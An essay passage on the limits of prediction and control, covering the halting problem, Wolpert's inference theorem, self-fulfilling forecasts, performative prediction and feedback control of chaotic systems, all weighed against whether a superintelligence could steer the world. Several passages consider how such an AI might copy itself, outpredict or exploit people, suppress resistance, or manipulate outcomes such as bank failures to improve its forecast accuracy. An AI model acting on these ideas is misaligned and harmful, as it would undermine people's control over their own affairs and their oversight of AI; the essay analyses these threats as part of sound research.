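The same result applies to any physical system that can act as a universal computer. The paper *Physical unknowables* argues that anyone who could answer every question about the future of such a system could also solve the halting problem, by building the program into the system and asking whether it ever reaches the state that means "stopped". The system can be perfectly deterministic, and the argument in fact relies on determinism, because the system has to carry out the program reliably.

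In 1990, Cristopher Moore showed that a system as simple as a single moving particle can be impossible to compute ahead of time. A computer's memory can be written as a long string of digits, and so can a particle's position. Moore designed a motion that stretches and folds space so that each step changes the position's digits exactly as a computer would change its memory. Whether the particle will ever enter a given region is then a version of the halting problem, so there is no general method for answering it, even if the starting position is known exactly. Some theorists think evolution needs this kind of undecidability to keep producing new things.

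Moore's particle needs a position with infinitely many meaningful digits, which real objects don't have. On a table one metre wide, a position accurate to the width of an atom has only about 33 binary digits. With so little memory, the computer Moore described could run only very small programs, and heat would soon scramble even those digits.

A deterministic system with a finite number of possible states must eventually repeat itself, so one could in principle answer any question about it by running it until it repeats, but in practice this may take far too long. Wolfram ran Rule 30 on small rings of cells and found that the number of steps before the pattern repeated grew roughly as 2^(0.63*n) for *n* cells. If this trend continues, a ring of 100 cells would repeat only after about 9 × 10¹⁸ steps.

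Undecidability also applies only to questions without a deadline. A forecaster can find out whether the particle enters the region within the next thousand steps by simulating those steps. Most practical questions have deadlines. An AI that wants a factory running by June does not need to know whether it would run forever.

### Predicting oneself

A simple argument supports the Foresight Institute's point that a predictor can't simulate its own calculations faster than it performs them. Suppose a computer could simulate any hour of its own activity in half an hour. It could then simulate that half-hour in a quarter of an hour, and so on, until it finished any calculation in almost no time, which is impossible. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* answers a supposed paradox about perfect predictors with the same point, that every universal predictor is too slow for some tasks, including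 predicting its own actions.

A related result, the Time Hierarchy Theorem, states roughly that some problems a computer can solve in a given time cannot be solved much faster. Predicting what an agent will decide might therefore take as much computation as the agent uses to decide. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, points out that this does not stop one agent, Alice, from predicting a different agent, Bob. If Alice has much more computing power than Bob, she can simulate him.

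### The device that does the opposite

A machine that defeats any prediction shown to it is easy to build. For example, a lamp could have a sensor that reads a forecast of whether the lamp will be on or off at noon, and a circuit that makes it do the opposite. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst asks what would happen if Laplace's intelligence met such a device. The intelligence seems able to work out what the lamp will do from the laws of nature and the starting conditions, yet any answer it reveals to the device is wrong. Dorst considers other philosophers' proposed solutions inadequate.

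Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the paradox does not make a deterministic universe fundamentally unpredictable. The lamp obeys the laws of nature throughout, and someone who watches without revealing a forecast can predict it easily. A forecaster who must reveal her answer has an impossible task, like finding a number that equals itself plus one, so her failure is not evidence that the lamp's behaviour is undetermined.

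A forecaster can therefore avoid the problem by keeping the prediction secret. Aaronson suggests that Alice seal her prediction in an envelope, or publish it in encrypted form and release the key afterwards. Public forecasts can also sometimes come true if the forecaster allows for people's reactions.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argues that keeping a prediction secret is not always enough to make it come true. He imagines a person who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. She has all the information the predictor has about her and can do the same calculations, so she works out the secret prediction and then does something else. If the information implied that she would choose a particular option, she would choose a different one, so it can't imply a true prediction of which option she will choose.

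In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson soon objected that Scriven's argument assumes both people have time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including all her calculations about the predictor, while the chooser has to reproduce all the predictor's calculations about her. If each needs at least one more step than the other, they cannot both finish. For any given predictor there could be a chooser with enough computing power to escape it, and for any given chooser there could be a predictor with enough to catch her. Scriven needed a chooser who could escape every possible predictor, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that one could exist.

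The theorem in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives a recipe for defeating any deterministic prediction program that has a fixed maximum running time. The experimenter builds an apparatus that runs the program on a complete description of the apparatus itself, then sets a switch to the opposite of the program's answer. This always works, but only because the apparatus can run the whole program before it acts, which requires at least as much computing power as the predictor has. People would have less computing power than a superintelligence, so they could not use this recipe against it.

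Scriven describes a simpler defence that needs no such power. If someone uses a quantum device to choose at random among *n* options, any predictor has a 1 in *n* chance of guessing right. Choosing among eight restaurants this way creates 3 bits of uncertainty that even a superintelligence cannot remove. But few people would want to choose a spouse or a medical treatment like this, and an AI might not care which restaurant they pick.

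A predictor that tries to control events also has a harder time keeping its forecasts secret. In another of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent reads a driver's record and refuses to cover him. The agent never states a forecast, but the refusal makes it obvious that he expects another accident, and the driver may become more careful and prove him wrong. An AI that acts on its forecasts may reveal them in the same way. If the driver's reaction prevents an accident, however, the failed forecast still serves an AI whose goal is safer roads.

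### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute has proved a limit on prediction that more computing power cannot overcome. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts from the fact that any predictor is part of the universe it predicts. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler version.

He uses two functions of the complete history *u* of the universe to describe a predictor. The setup *X*(*u*) includes the question the predictor is considering, and the conclusion *Y*(*u*) is its answer, yes or no. Let Γ(*u*) be some fact about the universe, such as the weather at noon. The predictor can *infer* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" This definition is lenient, since even an answer that is right by accident counts.

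Wolpert proves that every such device fails to infer at least one fact. Suppose Laplace's intelligence has to answer a question at eleven o'clock. Let S be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the intelligence is thinking "yes" at eleven. At ten, someone asks it whether the universe at noon will be outside S. If it thinks "yes" at eleven, the universe will be inside S, so it is wrong. If it thinks "no", the universe will be outside S, so it is also wrong.

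The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limits on computing power, so it would hold in a finite, deterministic universe, even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. Adding a second predictor to answer the questions the first one gets wrong doesn't help, because the two together count as one device, which has its own unanswerable question. Keeping the answer secret doesn't help either, because the question is about a consequence of the predictor's own computation.

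Wolpert therefore refutes Laplace's claim if the claim is that an intelligence inside the universe could predict everything. Within his framework, the theorem also rules out total control, because a device that controls a variable can also infer it. A device that controlled every variable could infer every fact, which is impossible.

However, the theorem may leave a predictor with only one yes-or-no question that it can't answer, and the question in the proof is a disguised version of "Will you answer no?" The theorem gives no reason to think that a superintelligence could not predict elections, epidemics or wars.

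Wolpert's result about two predictors is more relevant to rivalry. Suppose Alice and Bob can each consider any question, whatever the other is considering. Someone asks Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. Two independent predictors therefore can't both infer each other's conclusions, and in any group of them, at most one can infer all the others. This prevents two rival superintelligences from predicting each other perfectly, but it doesn't rule out dominance, because one could still predict the other.

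### The debate between Wolfram and Yudkowsky

In 2024, Wolfram and Yudkowsky debated the dangers of AI for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens human survival, mainly because it is hard to give an AI the right goals and it may develop goals that conflict with human values. Wolfram accepted that there could be risks but doubted that AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears. He thought it was important to first understand the basic nature of computational systems. They also discussed irreducibility as a limit on intelligence and in relation to probabilistic predictions.

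Irreducibility cannot settle their disagreement about goals, because an irreducible system can still reliably reach a goal, much as a chess program wins with moves its opponent could not have calculated. Irreducibility also makes an AI harder to check in advance, because running it may be the only way to find out what it will do.

Unpredictability would protect people only if every effective way of harming them depended on details the AI could not calculate in time. Some elaborate plans probably depend on such details. But an AI may need only rough forecasts to copy itself to many computers or to acquire more money than its opponents.

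## Predicting people who react to the prediction

A lamp that reads a forecast of its behavior and does the opposite makes every announced forecast wrong. People also react to forecasts. If a radio station predicts a traffic jam at five o'clock, some drivers leave early and the jam may never form. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money until it does. *Reflexivity* is the effect a prediction has on what it predicts when those concerned react to it. Two economists showed in 1954 that reflexivity does not necessarily make reliable public forecasts about society impossible.

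### When a published forecast can come true

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A published forecast makes some of her supporters complacent, and they stay at home. If a polling firm announces that her share will be *p*, her actual share is

*R*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.2*p*

The firm's forecast of 0.60 is correct as long as it stays private. If the firm announces 0.60, she gets 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 and loses. If it announces 0.50, she gets 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50, and the forecast comes true. Mathematicians call 0.50 a *fixed point* of *R* because the announcement and the result are the same.

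Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever the reaction is bounded and continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. A single vote share must fall in the range from 0 to 1, so an announcement of 0 can't be too high and an announcement of 1 can't be too low. If *R* has no jumps, some announcement in that range must be exactly right. When a forecast covers several quantities at once, such as many prices, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology.

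Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose her supporters care only about whether the firm expects her to win. If it predicts more than half the vote for her, many stay at home and she gets 45%. If it predicts half or less, they turn out and she gets 55%. Every possible announcement is therefore wrong, as with the lamp.

A large electorate is less likely to jump like this, because voters differ. One might stay home after a forecast of 52%, and another only after a forecast of 60%. The result still moves in steps of one vote, but if a small change in the forecast affects only a few people, at least one possible forecast will be wrong by only a few votes after people react to it.

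A correct public forecast can also be nearly useless. Suppose a woman reacts against predictions that she will accept a job, so that her chance of accepting falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the announced probability rises from 0% to 100%. The only correct announcement is then 50%, which tells an employer very little.

A correct forecast may exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole function *R*, including how far people will believe the announcement. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

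Trial and error sometimes works. If the polling firm always announces the previous election's result as its next forecast, its forecasts go from 0.60 to 0.48, 0.504 and 0.499, and the error shrinks to a fifth each time. Now suppose voters react more strongly, so that for forecasts near one half the result is 1.1 − 1.2*p*. A forecast of 0.50 would still be correct, but the same method now goes from 0.60 to 0.38, 0.644 and 0.327, further from the answer each time. A firm that knew the formula could announce 0.50 immediately. In cases like this, understanding people better would help a superintelligence, because it could calculate their reaction before announcing anything.

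### Steering by prediction

Palacio-Vera calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they think will be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, if a group contains enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. This holds even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe the forecast, because people revise their expectations after each error. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a forecast can come true because people believe it, so the forecaster can to some extent choose the outcome.

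Machine learning has its own version of this theory. Perdomo and colleagues introduced it in *Performative Prediction* (2020) for models whose predictions change the data they will later have to predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings, *D*(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for the model's loss on a data point *z*. The model's average loss in use is its *performative risk*:

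PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

A model θ* is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest possible average loss on the data that it produces itself:

θ* minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from *D*(θ*)

Retraining a stable model on new data therefore changes nothing. In the election example, the announcement of 0.50 is stable.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and a small change in the model causes only a sufficiently small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For the polling firm, if the loss is the squared error, the last condition requires the result to move by less than the forecast does. It holds when the slope of the reaction is 0.2 and fails when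 it is 1.2.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier rounds, not just the latest, reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems. For example, if the polling firm announced the average of the last two results, its forecasts would gradually settle on 0.50 even with the stronger reaction.

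A stable prediction isn't necessarily the most accurate one. Suppose an agency publishes a probability θ that each of many similar banks will fail within a year. Depositors react, so the actual chance of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.8θ. The agency's loss for each bank is the squared difference between θ and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The table shows three possible announcements.

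| Announced chance of failure | Banks that fail | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the announcement of 50% is stable, and its average loss is the highest of any announcement from 0% to 100%. The agency scores much better at either extreme because an extreme announcement makes the banks' fate more certain. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the general rule that the lowest achievable performative risk is never higher than the risk at a stable point. An AI that cared only about accuracy would have a reason to influence events, and in this example it would be indifferent between saving the banks and ruining them.

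### Opponents who don't want to be predicted

Voters and depositors react to forecasts, but they usually aren't trying to defeat the forecaster. In a contest, people do try. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Alice wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins a dollar from Alice if they differ. If Alice chooses heads with probability *a* and Bob with probability *b*, and neither knows the other's choice, Alice wins with probability

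*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If Bob tosses a fair coin each time, *b* is one half and the expression equals one half whatever Alice does, so even a superintelligence would win only half the rounds. If Bob chooses heads 60% of the time, Alice can win 60% of the rounds by choosing heads every time.

Bob's 60:40 choices are almost as unpredictable as a fair coin, with 0.97 bits of surprise per round instead of 1. Yet Alice gains 20 cents per round on average, and after a thousand rounds she is almost certain to be well ahead. A slight predictability can therefore produce a reliable outcome over enough rounds. Bob also has to avoid patterns. If he alternated between heads and tails, he would choose each half the time, but Alice could soon win every round.

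Randomising protects Bob only as far as the rules of the game allow. If he hides at random in one of ten rooms and Alice can search nine of them, she finds him 90% of the time. A person could likewise be perfectly unpredictable and still usually lose to an AI with far greater resources.

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) studies two rational players who try to learn each other's behaviour. They play a version of matching pennies once a day. The prizes are an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. They can learn only from each other's moves.

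A rational player who expects one move to be even slightly better will always choose it. Suppose Alice expects Bob to show tails, so she decides to show tails herself. If Bob predicts well, he foresees this and shows heads, which makes her prediction wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only when the two moves are exactly equally attractive. After ten days, Bob can have formed only a finite number of different forecasts from the moves so far, while the value he places on a milkshake could be any number within some range, so the chance that the two moves are exactly equally attractive to him is zero.

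This argument covers players who think only about the current day. Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead, if the uncertainty about the prizes is small. They proved that, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method the players use.

The theorem gives people only limited protection from a superintelligence. It requires both players to be perfectly rational. It also requires only one of them to fail to predict the other, so it doesn't rule out an AI that can predict a person who can't predict the AI. It assumes that players learn only from moves in the game, whereas an AI might learn what someone wants from other sources, such as years of purchases. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still see regular patterns in how often each move occurs.

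### An AI that changes its own environment

Trivedi and colleagues argue more broadly that people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to AI systems that treat the world as something fixed to be learned and exploited. Trivedi and colleagues call the result *endogenous non-stationarity*, meaning that a system's own behaviour changes how its environment works. In an imagined example set in 2027, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a meal even though tables are empty.

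They also describe a *self-undermining* property, which a system has if improving its performance on past data makes its performance in use worse. Let *J* be its performance in use, and let θ now measure how hard it exploits some pattern in other people's behaviour. Then

d*J*/dθ = (gain if others don't react) + (effect of others' reactions)

A tax authority might discover that evaders tend to claim a certain combination of expenses. Auditing those claims catches more evaders at first, but then tax advisers notice and their clients stop making such claims. If this reaction is strong enough, it outweighs the initial gain, and further effort on the old pattern makes the results worse.

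The proof assumes that other people's reactions are large and harm the system. It therefore shows when self-undermining occurs, but not how common it is. Some reactions make prediction easier. For example, Trivedi and colleagues cite a study in which auto-complete suggestions made people's writing less varied. A system that could estimate the second term could also work out when to stop optimising on old data.

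Trivedi and colleagues anticipate this objection and give three reasons why an AI couldn't simply model everyone's reactions:

- *Novelty.* No past data shows how people behave around a system more capable than any before it.
- *Reflexivity.* People who know that a system is predicting them may react to that fact as well as to any particular forecast.
- *Combinatorial explosion.* The number of ways in which many people, institutions and algorithms could behave together is too large to model.

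Novelty is a serious problem for a plan fixed before the system is released, but less so for a system that can start small and learn from people's responses. Trivedi and colleagues describe the adaptations as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind", which may be enough to control outcomes. A forecast can be correct even when people react to it, as the election example shows, though Foster and Young's theorem limits prediction between equally rational opponents.

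Combinatorial explosion matters most if the AI needs to predict what each person will do. Forty people choosing between two options can produce about a trillion combinations of choices, but the number who choose the first option can take only 41 values, from 0 to 40. A forecaster who needs only that number can ignore most of the differences between the combinations, just as someone can predict a room's temperature without tracking every molecule.

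Trivedi and colleagues cite financial markets as evidence that greater capability won't solve the problem. Decades of modelling haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts, because traders exploit any pattern they find until it disappears. This is good evidence about forecasters whose rivals are about as capable as they are. But a trader far more capable than everyone else could profit from a pattern for longer, although its trades would move prices and might reveal the pattern.

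They also argue that a system modelling its opponents' models of itself faces a regress that has to stop somewhere. However, as Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven suggests, a superintelligence could predict people without completing the regress, as long as it went further than they do.

### Ability and legitimacy

Trivedi and colleagues argue that for decisions to be legitimate, the people they affect must be able to contest them. This argument doesn't depend on any limit to prediction. They add that an AI can change what people want. If a video service gives its users a taste for extreme content and then supplies it, the fact that they keep watching doesn't show that the service is good for them.

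Part of this argument is factual. People who consider an arrangement illegitimate may resist it or withdraw from it until it stops working. An AI could try to predict, avoid or suppress this reaction too. The rest of the argument is moral. Trivedi and colleagues treat legitimacy as a condition that any solution must meet, rather than a preference to weigh against efficiency. This is a reason not to build or use an AI that ignores legitimacy, but such an AI could still control events.

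### How predictable people are

The best reply to the factual argument is that people adapt slowly and randomise badly, so a faster agent could model their reactions and stay ahead of them. Trivedi and colleagues support the claim that people adapt slowly. They note that developers can change an AI system's policy in days, while an organisation might need months, and that new skills, laws and social norms take weeks, months or years to develop. An AI that updates every day could treat many human habits as nearly fixed.

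People who try to invent a random series of heads and tails switch between them too often. In the 1950s, engineers at Bell Labs built simple machines that played matching pennies against people and won more than half the games by looking for repeated patterns.

But people can stop being exploited once they notice it. If Bob tossed a fair coin, he would lose 60 or more of 100 rounds less than 3% of the time, so losing that many should make him suspicious. He can then choose by coin toss, which removes Alice's advantage. A faster opponent gains more from playing many rounds before Bob notices than from predicting him afterwards.

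Recent AI models give some idea of how predictable people's choices are. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The experiments include gambles, memory tests and games in which people learn which of several slot machines pays best.

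Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each choice, Centaur received a description of the experiment and the person's earlier choices, then assigned a probability to every possible next choice. Its prediction error averaged 0.63 bits per choice, compared with 0.81 for the specialised models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Giving the actual choice a probability of about 64% every time would produce an error of 0.63 bits, and giving it about 57% would produce 0.81. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

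It also predicted choices in some experiments unlike those in its training data. That data included no games with exactly three slot machines, and in one such game the average surprise was 0.61 bits. Binz and colleagues had also deliberately left out logical reasoning, and in a study of it the average surprise was 2.4 bits. This was better than the original Llama model's 2.8, but left much more of people's behaviour unexplained than in the slot-machine game. Experiments differ in how many answers they allow, so these figures aren't a direct ranking of how predictable people are in each.

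These results support part of the reply. An improvement from 57% to 64% could greatly help an AI that dealt with the same people thousands of times. It would help much less in a single negotiation where one wrong guess could ruin the plan.

The tests also left out reflexivity, because the participants made their choices before Centaur existed and could not react to its predictions or try to prove them wrong. Its accuracy is therefore evidence that people are partly predictable when they have no reason to act unpredictably. Most participants came from Western, educated and fairly rich populations, and Marcel Binz, the lead researcher, said that other researchers still need to validate the model (Whalen, 2025, *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*).

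Another test suggests that skill at predicting people may not carry over to machines. In a study based on four economic games, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of people's responses but only 35% of an artificial agent's. A superintelligence would probably not have this weakness, since it could study other AI systems as well as people. But people who used AI to act for them would no longer be slow to adapt or bad at randomising, so a faster agent has the greatest advantage over people without such help.

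## Control by feedback instead of long-range forecasts

Most of the limits described so far apply to an agent that makes a forecast and then acts on it. An agent that keeps watching and correcting only needs to predict what will happen before its next correction, which may be a few thousandths of a second away. This is the main reply to the claim that chaos puts the world beyond control.

### Gwern's reply on pinball

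In an article on pinball, Heninger argued that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that professionals do play consistently, by avoiding the chaotic part of the table, as Heninger himself describes. Because they avoid the bounces, it makes no difference to them whether the ball's path is predictable for 12 bounces or 120. According to Gwern, the best players can keep a ball in play for days and stop only when exhausted.

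Gwern also argues that speed, forecast quality and force can substitute for one another. Someone who reacts very quickly can manage with poor forecasts and gentle corrections. For example, Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors without predicting its opponent's choice. It therefore beats even a player who chooses at random, which would protect them from any predictor. A high-speed camera detects the shape the person's fingers are starting to form, and the robot makes the winning shape so soon afterwards that people hardly notice the delay.

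Some chaotic systems have no insensitive region where a controller can stay. Pinball has such regions, but Gwern goes too far in claiming that any system that is very sensitive in some places must be very insensitive in others. One counterexample is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part of the result. Errors double at every step wherever the number is, so a controller would have to keep correcting.

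### The remark attributed to von Neumann

People who believe in control by feedback sometimes quote the mathematician John von Neumann: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." These are not his exact words. According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, they come from a book by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was describing from memory a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. Dyson's son George, a historian, words the quote differently and dates it to 1948 in *Turing's Cathedral* (2012).

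The idea does seem to be von Neumann's. George Dyson quotes a cover letter in which he wrote that the most conspicuous weather begins in unstable situations, which people could control or at least direct with practical amounts of energy. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann predicted that people would intervene in the weather and climate within a few decades. They might melt ice by spreading thin layers of coloured material over it, and hurricanes might be "corrected or at least depressed". But he thought the main difficulty would be predicting the effects of these measures in detail. Control therefore depends on prediction in the essay, although the famous remark makes it sound like a substitute.

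Weather control was part of von Neumann's plans for computers from the beginning. Martin's *Numerical Weather Prediction from The Mind of von Neumann to Reality* describes an 11-page proposal for predicting and controlling the weather, which the television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin drafted with von Neumann's help in October 1945. Von Neumann's group made the first successful computer forecast in 1950, but calculating one day's weather took 24 hours, much too slow to act on.

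Freeman Dyson recalled that von Neumann wanted to control the weather by using aircraft with smoke generators to warm or cool the air at unstable points, and expected this to be routine in the 1960s. Dyson thought the plan failed because of chaos, since a small push usually moves a chaotic system into another motion that is just as unpredictable. His objection is a good one for a single push, but a controller can observe the result and push again.

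### How much a controller has to observe

Let *x*(*t*) be a system's distance from its intended path at step *t*, and let *u*(*t*) be the controller's correction:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

If *a* is greater than 1 or less than −1, any error grows unless someone corrects it. Suppose a controller knows only that *x* lies somewhere in a range of width *L*. An observation of *R* bits tells her which of 2^*R* equal parts of the range contains *x*, which reduces the width to *L*/2^*R*. The next step multiplies this width by |*a*|. Her correction can move the whole range back towards zero, but can't make it narrower. The range therefore shrinks over time only if 2^*R* is greater than |*a*|, or

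*R* > log₂|*a*|

Control theorists call this the *data-rate theorem*, and they have proved that no cleverer scheme can manage with fewer bits.

In Heninger's simplified pinball game, errors grow at least fivefold with every bounce, so a controller needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per bounce to keep her uncertainty from growing. If errors grow exactly fivefold, 3 bits per bounce shrink her range of uncertainty to five eighths of its width each time, while with 2 bits it still grows by a quarter.

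To foresee 12 bounces without looking again, a forecaster must locate the ball at the start to within one part in 244 million, which takes about 28 bits. The controller also collects about 28 bits over 12 bounces, but spreads them across the observations, so none has to be very precise. Foreseeing a thousand bounces would take about 2,300 bits at the start, which no instrument could ever provide, while the controller would still need only 2.3 bits per bounce.

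Feedback also makes atomic vibrations matter much less. If the controller corrects the ball's path after every bounce, the errors from these vibrations grow only fivefold before she cancels most of them. If her camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error at the next bounce is about half a millimetre, which is small compared with a disk 4 cm across.

She also needs enough force. Suppose she can shift the ball by at most 1 mm after each bounce. She can then control it only while it is within 0.25 mm of the intended path, because an error of 0.25 mm grows to 1.25 mm and her correction brings it back to 0.25 mm. If she can act only after every third bounce, the error grows 125-fold between corrections, and she has to keep it within about 0.008 mm. This illustrates Gwern's point about substitution, since she can make up for being three times slower by keeping the ball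 31 times closer to its path or by pushing 31 times harder.

### Controlling chaos with small pushes

In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke of the University of Maryland published a method for controlling a chaotic system with tiny adjustments. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating paths that it could follow but doesn't stay on, because the smallest error drives it away. It eventually passes close to each of them, however. Their method is to wait until the system comes near one of these paths and then keep it on that path.

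The rule that replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*) shows how this works:

1. *Find a repeating path.* The simplest is a value that the rule leaves unchanged. Here it is 0.75, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75.
2. *Measure how errors grow near it.* Close to 0.75, each step doubles the error and reverses its direction. From 0.752, the sequence goes to about 0.746 and then 0.758.
3. *Measure the effect of a small adjustment.* Suppose the controller can change the number 4 in the rule slightly. Near 0.75, raising it by 0.01 raises the next value by about 0.0019.
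4. *Wait.* If she can change the 4 by at most 1%, she can cancel errors of up to about 0.004. The sequence usually comes that close to 0.75 within a few hundred steps.
5. *Correct and repeat.* At 0.752, she raises the 4 to 4.0213. The next value is 0.74996 instead of 0.746, so the next correction can be much smaller.

When a system has several variables, errors usually grow in some directions and shrink in others. The controller only has to cancel the growing part, since the rest disappears on its own. She doesn't need equations for the whole system, because she can estimate the path and the effects of her adjustments from recorded behaviour. Later in 1990, William Ditto and colleagues used the method on a metal ribbon that was bending chaotically in a magnetic field. They made the ribbon repeat a regular motion by slightly varying the field.

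Chaos can even help a controller, because small corrections have large effects in a chaotic system, just as small errors do. In the early 1980s, NASA wanted to send its satellite ISEE-3 to a comet, but the satellite had little fuel left. Engineers used small engine burns and five passes by the Moon, which changed its course far more than the same fuel would have on a less sensitive path. It reached the comet in 1985.

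Freeman Dyson's objection to weather control was therefore too general. Small pushes can control a chaotic system if the controller repeats them and knows what each will do. The weather is difficult to control mainly because errors can grow in a very large number of independent directions. The controller needs enough bits of information about each direction, and enough ways of pushing to correct the errors in all of them. Controlling a ribbon with one adjustable magnetic field is weak evidence that anyone could control the atmosphere.

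### An upright pendulum and a hot plasma

Anyone can balance a broom on the palm of a hand by watching it and moving the hand. In 1951, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained how to keep a pendulum upright without watching it at all, by shaking its pivot rapidly up and down. For a weight on a light, rigid rod, this works if

(*A*ω)² > 2*gL*

where *A* is how far the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the length of the rod. A 20 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm each way stays up at about 32 vibrations a second. On average, the shaking pulls the rod towards the vertical, and if it is fast enough this pull is stronger than gravity's tendency to tip the rod over.

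Gwern uses Kapitza's pendulum as an example of how simple a fast controller can be. Strictly, it is open-loop control, since nothing measures the rod's position. No measurement is needed because the pivot's vibration keeps small tilts from growing.

A tokamak needs feedback to control its plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into nuclei and electrons. The ring-shaped machine holds the plasma with magnetic fields in the hope of producing energy by nuclear fusion. Physicists usually stretch the plasma vertically because it performs better in that shape, but a stretched plasma tends to drift up or down and can hit the wall within milliseconds. Sensors detect the drift, and magnetic coils push the plasma back. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled a plasma this way by adjusting 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

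In February 2025, the French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 22 minutes. No one could have forecast the turbulence inside it for that long, but the controllers didn't need such a forecast to keep the plasma's position and shape within limits. This is outcome control in the sense used here. But plasmas sometimes collapse too suddenly for the controllers to correct, and researchers are trying to predict these collapses early enough to avoid them.

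### What long-range forecasts are worth

The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen asked how valuable long-range forecasts are to someone who can keep adjusting. Their model in *Prediction* (2018) fits a bakery that decides every week how many loaves to bake. If θ is the best number for that week, the bakery's loss is

½(new output − θ)² + ½α(new output − old output)²

The first part is the cost of baking too much or too little. The second is the cost of changing output, weighted by α. Changing output by 20 loaves at once costs twice as much as changing it by 10 in each of two weeks, so early warning helps by letting the baker change gradually.

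Each week she receives new forecasts for every future week. Millner and Heyen worked out the best way to use them. If α is 3 and she values each week's results 5% less than the previous week's, the rule is approximately

new output = 0.58 × old output + 0.19 × demand expected this week + 0.11 × demand expected next week + 0.06 × demand expected the week after + …

The weights keep falling by about 45% a week, so expected demand ten weeks ahead counts only about 0.25% as much as this week's. This is true even though α = 3 already represents high costs, at which her output follows less than 10% of the variation in demand.

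They then imagined that she could divide a fixed total of forecast accuracy among the coming weeks. She would put most of it into forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and very little into forecasts more than ten weeks ahead, even if changing output were extremely expensive. She will receive better forecasts for each week as it approaches. A simpler calculation that leaves this out can instead make the most distant forecasts the most valuable, because the distant future is the most uncertain.

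The result is strong support for feedback, but the model leaves out several difficulties:

- A "week" in the model is really the time between forecast updates. Ten steps are ten days for a daily weather forecast but two and a half years for a quarterly forecast of inflation.
- The baker can always recover from a mistake. Nothing in the model resembles a burst dam or a war, where a warning that comes too late may be worthless.
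- Some decisions can't be adjusted. Millner and Heyen accept that a farmer choosing what to plant needs a forecast for the whole growing season.
- The baker's choices don't affect demand. The economists say their model suits people and firms better than large organisations that change their own surroundings.

The last difficulty matters especially for a superintelligence, because an AI powerful enough to steer the world would also change what it was trying to predict. People would react to it, which could make even short forecasts less reliable. But much of what happened would depend on the AI's own decisions, which could make some long-range forecasts easier.

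### What feedback requires

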